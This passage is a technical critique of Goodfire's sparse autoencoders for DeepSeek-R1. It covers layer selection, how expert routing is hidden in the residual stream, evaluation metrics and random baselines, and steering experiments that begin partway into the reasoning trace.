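| 5 | 48.05 | 14 | 45.48 | 23 | 46.07 |
| 6 | 46.59 | 15 | 48.97 | 24 | 46.38 |
| 7 | 46.04 | 16 | 46.67 | 25 | 48.46 |
| 8 | 45.69 | 17 | 48.09 | 26 | 45.84 |
| 9 | 47.13 | 18 | 49.42 | 27 | 47.59 |
| 10 | 46.58 | 19 | 47.66 | | |

Layer 17, which is at about the same relative depth as R1's layer 37, scored 48.09%, a point above the average of 47.1%. Layer 18 scored highest. These scores give only weak support to Goodfire's choice, because layer 16 scored 46.67% and layer 14 scored lowest. If a layer's suitability depended smoothly on depth, neighbouring layers shouldn't differ this much.

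Wang and colleagues take the results as confirmation that the layer matters, but their other experiments suggest that much of the variation is noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so three more correct answers on it account for 1.7 of the 3.9 points between layers 14 and 18. In another experiment, they kept the layer fixed and varied how long the source model had trained. The final score was 44.73% with no additional training steps, 47.98% with one, and 44.43% with ten. A single step changes a model very little, yet the score rose by 3.25 points, nearly as much as the whole range across layers.

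Wang and colleagues also tried to predict good layers by counting "reasoning features", which they defined as features active on both markers that enclose a reasoning trace and on nothing else in R1's system prompt. Layer 18 had the best score but no such features, while layer 19 had the most, five, and scored 47.66%. The correlation between the table's counts and scores across all 26 layers works out at about −0.2. A feature for two formatting markers is also unlikely to reveal much about reasoning.

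The researchers do report a coarser match between feature counts and scores. They fitted three bell curves to the distribution of each over the layers. The centres were at layers 4.9, 14.5 and 22.7 for the counts and 5.6, 15.1 and 23.0 for the scores, and the researchers call this structure a robust predictor of performance. But the scores are nearly flat across the layers, and dividing layers 2 to 27 into three equal parts gives similar centres, at about 5.8, 14.5 and 23.2. The match is therefore weak evidence that reasoning is organised into three groups of layers.

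Even if one layer had clearly performed best, that result would have been hard to apply to R1. The model in *Resa* is dense, and its autoencoders reconstruct the output of a feed-forward network rather than the residual stream. The EleutherAI autoencoders that Wang and colleagues used as their default starting point do the same. Information missing from one layer's feed-forward output can still be in the residual stream at that depth, because earlier layers may have added it.

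### Different experts, same sum

The accumulation causes a different problem in a mixture-of-experts model. At the end of layer 37, a token's vector in R1 is the sum of its starting vector, 38 attention outputs, three dense feed-forward outputs, 35 shared-expert outputs and 280 routed-expert outputs. An autoencoder on the residual stream receives only the total of these 357 vectors.

An invented example with vectors of three numbers and two routed experts per token shows what this hides. Two tokens arrive at the same expert layer with different vectors, so the router sends the first to experts A and B, with equal weights, and the second to experts C and D, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

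| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming vector | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Shared expert | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| One routed expert | A: 0.5 × (4, 0, 2) = (2, 0, 1) | C: 0.75 × (2, 4, 0) = (1.5, 3, 0) |
| Other routed expert | B: 0.5 × (0, 6, 2) = (0, 3, 1) | D: 0.25 × (2, 0, 8) = (0.5, 0, 2) |
| Sum of the routed experts | (2, 3, 2) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Outgoing vector | (3, 4, 2) | (3, 4, 2) |

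No expert processed both tokens, but the routed experts' contributions add up to the same vector for each token, and the totals are also the same. The toy autoencoder with five features and k = 2 would represent both tokens with feature 1 at strength 5 and feature 2 at strength 2, with no reconstruction error. Its output would not show that different experts had processed the two tokens.

An exact coincidence like this is very unlikely with 7,168 numbers, so the outgoing vector probably carries hints about which experts contributed to it. But the training loss doesn't specifically reward an autoencoder for preserving those hints, and with 128 active features per token, it may leave many of them in the reconstruction error.

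This has little effect on influence claims. Layers 38 to 60 also receive only the total, so predicting what R1 does with the vector from there on doesn't require knowing which experts wrote it. Computation claims are harder to support, because a full test would include finding out what activates the feature. A "backtracking" feature might become active at layer 37 because a few experts in earlier layers detected a contradiction, or because the shared experts responded to the word "Wait". The autoencoder would give the same reading in both cases.

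The residual stream at the end of the layer also doesn't explain why the router chose those experts, because the choice depended on the vector before the experts' outputs were added and on the load-balancing corrections.

### What routing studies add

The autoencoders leave out the experts. Recording which experts R1 selects helps fill this gap only if the selection is informative. Earlier studies of mixture-of-experts models had mostly found that the selection followed a token's identity more than its meaning.

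Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested this on R1 with words that have more than one sense. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. They asked R1 to define the word in context and counted how many of the eight selected experts the two sentences shared at each layer. If routing depended only on the token, the word's sense should not affect this overlap.

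They compared R1 with two Mixtral models, which select two of eight experts. To account for overlap by chance, they calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

Two random selections of eight experts out of 256 share 8 × 8/256 = 0.25 experts on average. If R1 selects four of the same experts for both sentences, the score is (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or about 0.48. For Mixtral, the expected overlap is 0.5, so one shared expert gives a score of (1 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

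In all three models, overlap was lower when the senses differed (p < 0.001). The difference was larger in R1 than in Mixtral, and in every model it was largest in the intermediate layers. So R1's routing carries some information about meaning, probably mostly around the depths of Goodfire's autoencoders. The experiment doesn't show that training R1 to reason caused its larger difference. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that R1's larger number of experts may be responsible, and they did not test DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture.

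Even informative routing may be too coarse to identify what a model is doing. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts of six smaller models, from the Qwen, GLM and OLMoE families. Each expert consists of many neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by how active it is. The researchers scored a neuron's importance for a domain, such as mathematics, medicine or code, as

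$$I = \sqrt{\sum_t \left(p_t\, a_t\right)^2}\;\lVert w \rVert$$

where p_t is the router's weight on the expert at token t, a_t is the neuron's activity and w is its output vector. A neuron scores highly if it often adds something large to the stream. It gets no credit on tokens for which the router didn't select its expert.

For each domain and layer, Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons, then repeated the selection on different texts. Two selections from the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, depending on the model, and two from different domains by 15–24%. Random selections would overlap by about 6%. The difference persisted after they corrected for how often the router used each expert, so routing alone didn't explain it.

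Most experts nonetheless contained neurons for several domains. For a typical domain, between 13% and 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of the neurons selected for that domain alone. In most of the models, the router sent those experts clearly more text from that domain. This explains how earlier studies could disagree, since a router can send an expert more mathematical text even though that expert also handles other domains. If the same is true of R1, which was not among the six models, a label such as "expert 138 in layer 37" doesn't identify a function.

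Which neurons were selected also depended on the format of the task. For similar content, the neurons selected for multiple-choice questions and for text generation overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61–67% within a format. Comparing the experts or neurons active in a reasoning trace with those active in the final answer therefore has the same problem as comparing features.

### Other places to train an autoencoder

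Researchers could train autoencoders at other points of the same layer. Each choice answers one question and leaves another open.

| Vector | What the features describe | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | everything the model has added so far | which part of the model added it |
| Output of the whole expert layer | what this layer adds | how the experts divided the work |
| Output of one expert | what this expert adds | why the router selected it |
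| Input to the router | what the router bases its scores on | what the experts then do |

Training on single-expert outputs would resolve the example with experts A to D, but it would leave less data per expert and could require many more weights. If the load is balanced, each routed expert in R1 processes 8/256, or 1/32, of the tokens, which is around 41 million of the roughly 1.3 billion estimated for OpenR1-Math. Giving each of the 256 experts a separate autoencoder as large as Goodfire's math one would take about 105 billion weights for one layer. Smaller autoencoders, or one shared by all experts, would need fewer. The residual stream remains more convenient for steering because a direction can be added to it whichever experts the router has selected.

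Olson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the vectors that enter the router at layer 7 of R1 itself, with 28,672 features, the same number as Goodfire's math autoencoder. Their paper dates from February 2025, so Goodfire's description of its autoencoders as the "first ever" for R1 is wrong. Goodfire's narrower claim that they were the first public ones could still be right, since Olson and colleagues may have trained theirs without releasing it.

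Olson and colleagues chose layer 7 as a compromise between early layers, where experts correspond clearly to tokens, and later ones, where expert selection is more varied. The activations came from R1 playing 100 steps of a simulated laboratory task in which it had to start a reactor. The researchers then picked the feature most active on "Wait" and listed ten tokens on which it was active, including "bet", "probably", "fail" and "attempt". Five experts were each selected for at least half of these tokens. From this they infer that R1's experts specialise by thought process.

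I don't think the evidence supports that inference.

The training set had only 200,000 tokens, about seven per feature, and the training run passed over them roughly 600 times, so many features may have memorised particular passages. Olson and colleagues also list three of the five experts (81, 89 and 138) for words such as "reactor" and "microscope", so they may just be experts that R1 uses often in this task. A comparison with ten randomly chosen tokens from the same traces would have helped settle this.

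The approach is still promising because a router's calculation is simple. Leaving aside some rescaling, a feature's effect on an expert's raw score is the feature's strength times the dot product of its direction and the expert's router vector. A feature at strength 5 with a dot product of 0.2 raises the raw score by 1. *RouterInterp* (2026) uses autoencoder features in a similar way to predict and explain routing, and reports that routing depends on several features at once. Goodfire's features could be used for a rough version of this at layer 38, whose router receives the layer 37 vector plus the output of one attention block. Because later routers depend on the layer 37 vector, replacing it with an imperfect reconstruction could change which experts they select.

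Transcoders are another option. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that an autoencoder describes what is represented at a point in the model, while a transcoder describes how part of the model transforms that representation. It also warns that a transcoder can accurately predict that part's output while using a different mechanism from the model's own.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes a preliminary attempt to trace influence through individual experts. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has one shared expert and 128 routed ones per layer, the routed experts together had less than half of the influence in most layers. The paper leaves open whether they matter less there or the tracing method is flawed. If the shared expert also dominated in R1, ignoring the routing would lose less than the count of 280 routed outputs suggests. However, Klagges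 and colleagues' hybrid model is evidence against this, since it gained much of R1's reasoning performance from R1's routed experts alone.

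## Measurements published with the DeepSeek-R1 autoencoders

Goodfire's announcement calls the two R1 autoencoders "state-of-the-art". Researchers who release an autoencoder usually publish measurements that let others check such a claim: how closely it reconstructs the activations, how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces them, how many features are dead, and how well the feature descriptions predict when features are active. All of these measurements can overstate an autoencoder's quality, and none captures a complication that mixture-of-experts models add.

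### Reconstruction error

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the autoencoder's squared error with the error of a trivial guess that always predicts the average activation:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here t runs over tokens and x̄ is the average. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing x̄ for every token. Many papers instead report 1 − FVU and call it explained variance.

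The toy autoencoder had a squared error of 1 on the activation (3.8, 3.4, 2). If the average activation is (1.8, 2.4, 0), guessing the average is off by (2, 1, 2), which has a squared length of 9, so the FVU for this token is 1/9, or 11%. If the autoencoder has a squared error of 2 on a second token, and guessing the average has a squared error of 3, the FVU over both tokens is (1 + 2)/(9 + 3) = 25%.

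The FVU formula adds up errors across tokens before dividing, so a few tokens with very large activations can dominate the result. R1 has such tokens near the start of its traces. Suppose that guessing the mean activation gives an error of 1,000 on one token in 100 and an error of 1 on each of the others. An autoencoder that reconstructs the large token exactly and misses half the variance of the other 99 has an FVU of 49.5/1,099, or 4.5%. An FVU for R1 would be hard to interpret without knowing how the calculation treated these tokens. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling all activations to the same length.

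"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" fits a formula that predicts the reconstruction error of a GPT-4 autoencoder from its width and k. For the width and k of R1's math autoencoder (28,672 features and 128), the formula gives an error of about 0.40. This isn't an estimate for R1, because the formula comes from a different model and a later relative depth (five-sixths of the way through), and OpenR1-Math is so uniform that it is probably easier to reconstruct than general text. But it shows that a competently trained autoencoder of this size can leave a large part of the activation unexplained.

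### The splice test

Squared error treats every direction alike, while the model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. The splice test measures the damage directly. Researchers run the model on text it hasn't seen and record its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They then repeat the run with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and again with zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual score, loss recovered, which is

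$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{recon}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the loss is 2.0 for the unmodified model, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros, the score is (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2) = 98%. A reconstruction that raises the loss more than zeros do gets a negative score.

A score of 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline replaces the residual stream with zeros, which destroys nearly everything the model has computed. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% for their largest autoencoder on GPT-4, but GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer the compute comparison for this reason. The increase in loss is also informative, since an increase of 0.2 means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 18% on (geometric) average, because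 e^−0.2 is about 0.82.

In the splice test, the model reads a finished text, so it gets the right preceding tokens at every step and its mistakes can't accumulate. For a reasoning model, I would also want a more demanding test that measures how many problems R1 still solves when it writes whole traces with the reconstruction in place. An autoencoder could do well on the first test and badly on the second if it lost something that R1 needs only at a few decisive steps.

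### Dead features and scored descriptions

The share of dead features is the fraction of an autoencoder's features that never activate on a test set. If 2,000 of the math autoencoder's 28,672 features never activated, the share would be 7%. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, and they cite an earlier autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. The result depends on the length and kind of text. A feature that activates once in 20 million tokens will often count as dead under the 10-million-token rule, and a feature for poetry will seem dead on a set of algebra problems.

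Researchers score a description by giving it to a language model judge along with new passages. In a detection test, the judge picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge predicts whether the feature was active on those tokens. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the judge predicts the feature's strength on each token, and researchers measure how well the predictions correlate with the true values.

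A common way to summarise the judge's answers is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The overly broad description of the "don't stop" feature had 100% recall and 10% precision across 1,000 instances of "stop", so its F1 was 2 × 0.1 × 1/1.1 = 0.18. If the test instead used 50 passages where the feature is active and 50 random passages, only one of which contains "stop", the same description would have a precision of 50/51 and an F1 of 0.99. The score depends on whether the test includes passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature, since those expose the error.

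The score also depends on the share of passages that are positive, so a description score means little unless that share is published with it. A judge that always answers "active" gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of the passages are positive but only 0.26 when 15% are. *RouterInterp* uses this to explain why its scores look lower than another paper's.

### When a small error changes the experts

A small change in input usually changes a dense layer's output only slightly, but it may change an expert layer's output much more, because the router either selects an expert or doesn't. If two experts have almost the same score at the cut-off, a tiny reconstruction error can swap one for the other.

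In this invented example, the router selects two of four experts. To keep the arithmetic short, each score is a dot product, and there is no shared expert or load-balancing correction. The router originally receives the vector (10, 5, 3.9). With an autoencoder inserted at an earlier layer, it receives (10, 4.875, 4).

| Expert | Router vector | Original score | Score after splicing | Expert's output |
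|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.06, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (5, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0.08, 0) | 0.40 | 0.39 | (0, 10, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.39 | 0.40 | (0, 0, 10) |
| D | (0.01, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | (1, 0, 0) |

The squared error in the incoming vector is about 0.026, which is 0.02% of the vector's squared length of 140. Before splicing, the router selects A and B with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and together they add (3, 4, 0). After splicing, it selects A and C with the same weights, and they add (3, 0, 4). The outgoing vector should be (13, 9, 3.9) but is (13, 4.875, 8). Its squared error is about 34, or 13% of the correct vector's squared length. If the router had kept A and B, the squared error would have stayed at about 0.026.

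The example exaggerates the effect of a single swap. R1 selects eight routed experts in each layer, so the one at the cut-off typically has about an eighth of the weight or less, and two experts with similar scores may also have similar outputs. But 23 expert layers follow layer 37, with a total of 184 selections per token, and a swap in one layer changes the input to all the later ones.

Small rounding differences can change which experts a model selects. In reinforcement learning, labs often use one program to generate a model's answers and another to train on them, and the two round numbers slightly differently. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, then ran the same text through the other. About 10% of the routers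 selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different selection in at least one layer.

Ma and colleagues then forced the second program to use the experts that the first had selected. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for a dense model. This is good evidence that differences in expert selection caused most of the extra disagreement. The average disagreement was small throughout, but it was concentrated in certain tokens. The share of tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two was initially about ten times that of the dense model, and using the same experts in both programs reduced it to about the dense model's level.

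*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 24 expert layers that selects four experts in each. The two programs disagreed in an average of 3.69 layers per token and agreed in all 24 on only 8.0% of tokens. The typical disturbance to the model's next-token scores was 0.240 where all layers agreed and 0.457 where at least seven disagreed. This link between disagreement and disturbance is only a correlation, since larger rounding differences on a token could separately cause both more swaps and more disturbance.

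An autoencoder's reconstruction error is normally far larger than a rounding error, so it would probably swap many more experts. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this for any mixture-of-experts model. The closest result is in *RouterInterp*, which predicts the router's selections in gpt-oss-20b from autoencoder features. The predictions were weakest at layer 16, where the autoencoders also had their worst FVU (0.19–0.23). This suggests that some of the information the router uses is in the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. But the experiment didn't put the reconstruction back into the model, so it didn't measure how many selections would change.

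Anyone who runs a splice test on R1 should therefore report, for each layer after 37, the share of the original experts that the router still selects, which is one half in the example. They should report the same share for two ordinary runs, since some experts will change even without an autoencoder. The method of Ma and colleagues can then separate the loss caused by swapped experts from the loss caused directly by reconstruction error. If the loss is 2.0 for the unmodified model, 2.3 with the reconstruction, and 2.2 with the reconstruction and the original experts held in place, a third of the added loss comes from swapped experts.

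If most of the loss came from expert swaps, the problem would be that later routers are sensitive to small errors, and the features might still describe layer 37 well. Swaps would also matter in an experiment that deletes a single feature, because the deletion could change R1's answer by swapping a few experts that have nothing to do with the feature's label.

### What Goodfire reported

The table compares this list with the announcement, the model card and the math autoencoder's configuration file. The last column lists the minimum an outside researcher would need to fill each gap.

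| Measurement | Published there? | What it takes to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 128 for math, nothing for general reasoning | R1's activations at layer 37 |
| Fraction of variance unexplained | no | R1's activations at layer 37 |
| Loss recovered | no | running all of R1 with the autoencoder inserted |
| Share of experts unchanged | no | the same run, with the routing recorded |
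| Share of dead features | no | for an estimate, the example databases |
| Description scores | no | for an estimate, the databases and a language model |

Goodfire may have published these figures in the separate GitHub repository that holds its usage instructions. But nothing on the two pages that most users will read supports the phrase "state-of-the-art". The phrase's meaning is also unclear, since there was no other public autoencoder for R1 to compare with. Goodfire does call the release early work and says that autoencoders have known limitations.

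Papers that release sparse autoencoders ordinarily report reconstruction fidelity. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers Qwen3 models, sets aside a billion tokens for evaluation and measures variance explained and how much of the model's performance is recovered when the reconstructed activations are spliced back in.

Goodfire published more about evaluation with its earlier release for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, though less than it first seems. It reports an L0 of 91 for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one, and says it checked the autoencoders on "typical sparsity and fidelity metrics". It also describes a test in which it steered the models towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate or sounding melancholy, on prompts that included greetings, creative writing and factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet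 then scored each response from 0 to 10 for coherent behaviour and relevance to the task.

However, the Llama announcement doesn't include the fidelity figures or the average steering score from the tests Goodfire ran. In the R1 announcement, Goodfire doesn't say whether it ran the same tests. That announcement has two steering demonstrations, each on a single prompt, and Goodfire says it hasn't yet investigated the effects systematically.

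A researcher without access to R1 can estimate the bottom two rows of the table, the share of dead features and the description scores. A feature that never activated should have no examples in the databases, or only examples with a strength of zero, so counting these features gives a rough share of dead ones. For description scores, the researcher could write a description from half of a feature's examples and test it on the other half, mixed with examples from other features. This test would not cover weak activations, which the databases leave out, and a few of the examples from other features might also activate the feature being tested, but the results would still be more informative than the announcement.

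### Five examples and a map

Goodfire picked its five showcased features by hand. Even if it had drawn them at random and all five had been convincing, the true share of convincing features could be as low as 55%, because at that share a random draw of five would all be convincing about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

A small random sample of features would be much better than a curated list. If readers who didn't know the labels found a clear pattern in 70 of 100 sampled features, the 95% confidence interval for the whole autoencoder would be roughly 61% to 79%. This would require only the databases and a few hours of reading. The sample should include the boring or incoherent-looking features that the list leaves out.

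The feature map was made with UMAP, which distorts larger distances, so the gap between two clusters or the size of one shouldn't be read as a measurement. UMAP can also produce clumps from data with no real clusters. Goodfire doesn't say in its announcement what the positions are based on. If they are based on the features' directions, finding several features about checking arithmetic side by side is some evidence that R1 stores related things in related directions. If they are based on the text of the labels, those features would appear together regardless of their directions, because their labels are similar.

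The map is useful for finding features to test. To use it as evidence, one would find each feature's nearest neighbour using the 7,168-number directions rather than the two-dimensional picture, then check whether the two features' labels share a subject more often than they do after the labels are shuffled.

### Good scores from random networks

Even if Goodfire had published high description scores, those scores would have needed a baseline, because two groups have gotten good scores from networks that were partly or entirely random.

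In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The copies can't predict text. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's starting vector, so the same token never produced the same vector twice.

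Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were scored with a fuzzing test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

One likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own consistent direction. An autoencoder can recover these directions, and a description such as "active on the word 'wait'" will then predict the feature's activity almost perfectly, even though the network is untrained. A high score for a feature of R1 therefore supports only the pattern claim that the description fits the text. It doesn't show that R1 acquired the feature in training or uses it. The result doesn't undermine the splice test, since a random network's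 loss is very high with or without an autoencoder.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Five of the six authors also wrote *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, which used ReasonScore to find reasoning features, so these critics are not hostile to the method.

The first test used artificial data built from known directions. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the autoencoders had the correct width and L0. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common.

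The top-k design was the exception, recovering 43% of the directions in this test and 99.9% when all directions were equally common. That is somewhat reassuring for R1's math autoencoder, which also keeps a fixed number of features per token. But top-k mostly missed rare directions, and a feature that detects subtle errors in proofs could easily be rare. The test was also simpler than real data, because the artificial directions were active independently of one another.

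Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small dense model, with part of each autoencoder held at or near its random starting values. One baseline had completely fixed feature directions, another had a fixed encoder, and a "soft-frozen" one let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or higher. Their main comparison is close on nearly every measure:

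| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The explained variance of 0.79 comes from the soft-frozen baseline, whose directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can align with a real one far better than chance allows. With completely fixed directions, explained variance dropped to 0.58, and the editing score for one design fell from at least 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even with fixed directions, the encoder could still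 learn when each feature should be active.

Training the directions therefore helps more than the headline numbers suggest. But the experiment shows that a description score of 0.87, reported without a baseline, is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

Both groups present their results as criticism of the measurements. Korznikov and colleagues write that their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to fault the metrics instead of the autoencoders. They also cite contrary evidence from earlier work. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess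 model than in a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap narrows as language models get larger, and that chess positions lack the sparse structure that words give text.

Testing autoencoders on something other than their own descriptions would defend them better. *RouterInterp* had a language model explain which tokens an expert receives. The explanations had an average F1 of 0.495 when the model was shown passages grouped by autoencoder feature, compared with 0.417 when the passages were chosen by the router's score alone. Running the same comparison with a partly random autoencoder would show how much of this gain depends on learned directions.

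Collecting the activations would be the most demanding part of running a random baseline for R1. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each of their Gemma autoencoders. Those autoencoders have about 340 million weights each, which makes them not much smaller than R1's math autoencoder.

Another check takes less compute and may not require running R1. For each feature, Heap and colleagues added up the activation on each distinct token in its top examples, then calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. A feature that is active only on "wait" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over 16 different tokens has 4 bits. In the trained Pythia models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones it tended to stay low. If Goodfire's databases record the activation strength on each token, anyone could calculate this for all the supposed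 reasoning features. Low entropy would suggest that a feature is mostly a word detector, but high entropy would prove little by itself, since the noise control had high entropy too.

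## Steering experiments on DeepSeek-R1

Steering changes a feature, so it can test whether that feature influences the model's output. Reconstruction errors and description scores can't show this, because they can be measured without changing any feature. Goodfire steered R1 with features from its autoencoders and published two demonstrations. It also reported two findings that it had not encountered in non-reasoning models: steering fails if it begins at the start of the reasoning trace, and steering too strongly brings back R1's original behaviour.

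### Two demonstrations

The usual way to steer is to add a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is a token's activation at the chosen layer, v is the feature's direction and α is the strength. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) does this on every token the model generates. Another method, clamping, sets the feature to a fixed strength whatever it was before. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) clamps features and then adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back, so that only the chosen feature changes. In the toy autoencoder described earlier, feature 2 had strength 2, so adding it at α = 5 raises it to 7, while clamping it to 5 raises it by only 3. Clamping can also remove a feature by setting it to 0, whereas adding it at α = 0 has no effect.

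Goodfire doesn't give its steering formula. One of its demonstrations has a setting labeled "No Steering" where the other has a strength of 0, which suggests that Goodfire steered by adding the feature's direction.

| | First demonstration | Second demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What is 1024 times 2? | What is the meaning of life? |
| Feature | 22286, "Division" | 15072, "Answer Quickly" |
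| Intended effect | swap the operator | spend less time thinking |
| Strengths offered | 0 to 10 | 1 to 10, or no steering |
| Apparently successful | 5, 6 and 7 | 5, 6 and 7 |

The division example is the more convincing of the two. If R1 swaps the operator, its answer changes from 2048 to 512, and a random disturbance is unlikely to produce 512. A shorter trace is weaker evidence, because trace length varies from run to run and many kinds of damage could end a trace early. Goodfire doesn't report how many times it tested each steering strength or how much shorter the traces became. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* does report an average for its steering of other reasoning models, whose traces became 20.5% longer.

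The strengths also have no stated unit. If v has length 1, a strength of 6 adds a vector half as long as an activation of length 12, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 120. Activation length varies considerably with depth and between models, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of each activation's length. A range of 5 to 7 on Goodfire's scale is little guide to which strengths would work at another layer.

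Repeating the demonstrations also requires guessing which autoencoder they used. Both feature numbers are below 28,672, so either released autoencoder could contain them. A user should look up both numbers in both example databases before steering.

### Steering from the first token

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response. This failed with R1, and steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire doesn't say whether the failed attempts left the answers unchanged or garbled them.

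Goodfire hypothesizes that such opening phrases were so common in R1's training traces that the model effectively treats them as part of the prompt. More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire also found that tokens with unusually strong activations, which it normally sees at the beginning of a response, occur towards the end of this opening in R1. The opening probably comes from the conversational traces DeepSeek used for fine-tuning.

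If Goodfire left the steering on for the rest of the trace, as its usual method implies, the failed and successful runs differ only in whether Goodfire also steered the opening, perhaps a dozen tokens. In that case, steering those tokens must do some lasting harm. The prompt hypothesis doesn't explain this harm by itself, because steering a prompt often causes no problems. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, steer every position of the prompt, and Jørgensen and Hansen steer every token, including the special one at the start of the text. Both get steering to work in models without reasoning training.

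The strong activations could be the source of the missing harm. Goodfire calls these tokens attention sinks, a term other researchers use for tokens that draw a large share of attention from later ones. The huge values are usually called massive activations, and the two tend to occur together. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced massive activations in several models to a few experts, ten of them in R1. When they made R1 skip those ten, its average score on five reasoning and coding benchmarks fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, and it solved no AIME problems. Skipping ten random experts left the average at 75.5%.

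So R1 depends on whatever produces these activations, but steering at layer 37 may not disturb them. In the models Su and colleagues examined, massive activations typically form in early layers, before the steering takes effect. Steering can affect the early layers at later tokens only by changing the words R1 writes. A vector of fixed size also changes an unusually large activation proportionally less than an ordinary one. If the sinks are involved, the likelier route is through layers 38 to 60, which receive the steered vectors.

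A simpler explanation is that steering stops R1 from writing its usual opening. Nearly all its English traces start the same way, so a trace that starts differently is unlike most of what R1 learned to continue. One experiment would distinguish this explanation from Goodfire's by steering from the first token while forcing R1 to write the standard opening. Steering should then work if the unfamiliar wording caused the failure, but still fail if steering the opening is harmful because R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt.

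The position of the strong activations is also weaker evidence for a boundary than it looks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds such activations almost exclusively on first tokens and on delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2 also attend heavily to tokens other than the first. *House of Cards* (2024) finds that the strong activations in Mistral-7B fall on the first full stop instead of the first token, unless the text begins with the special start marker. None of these models is a reasoning model. Goodfire doesn't list the tokens, so the sink near the end of R1's opening could simply be on a punctuation mark. It would then be unclear why the sink didn't form on the earlier punctuation in the prompt.

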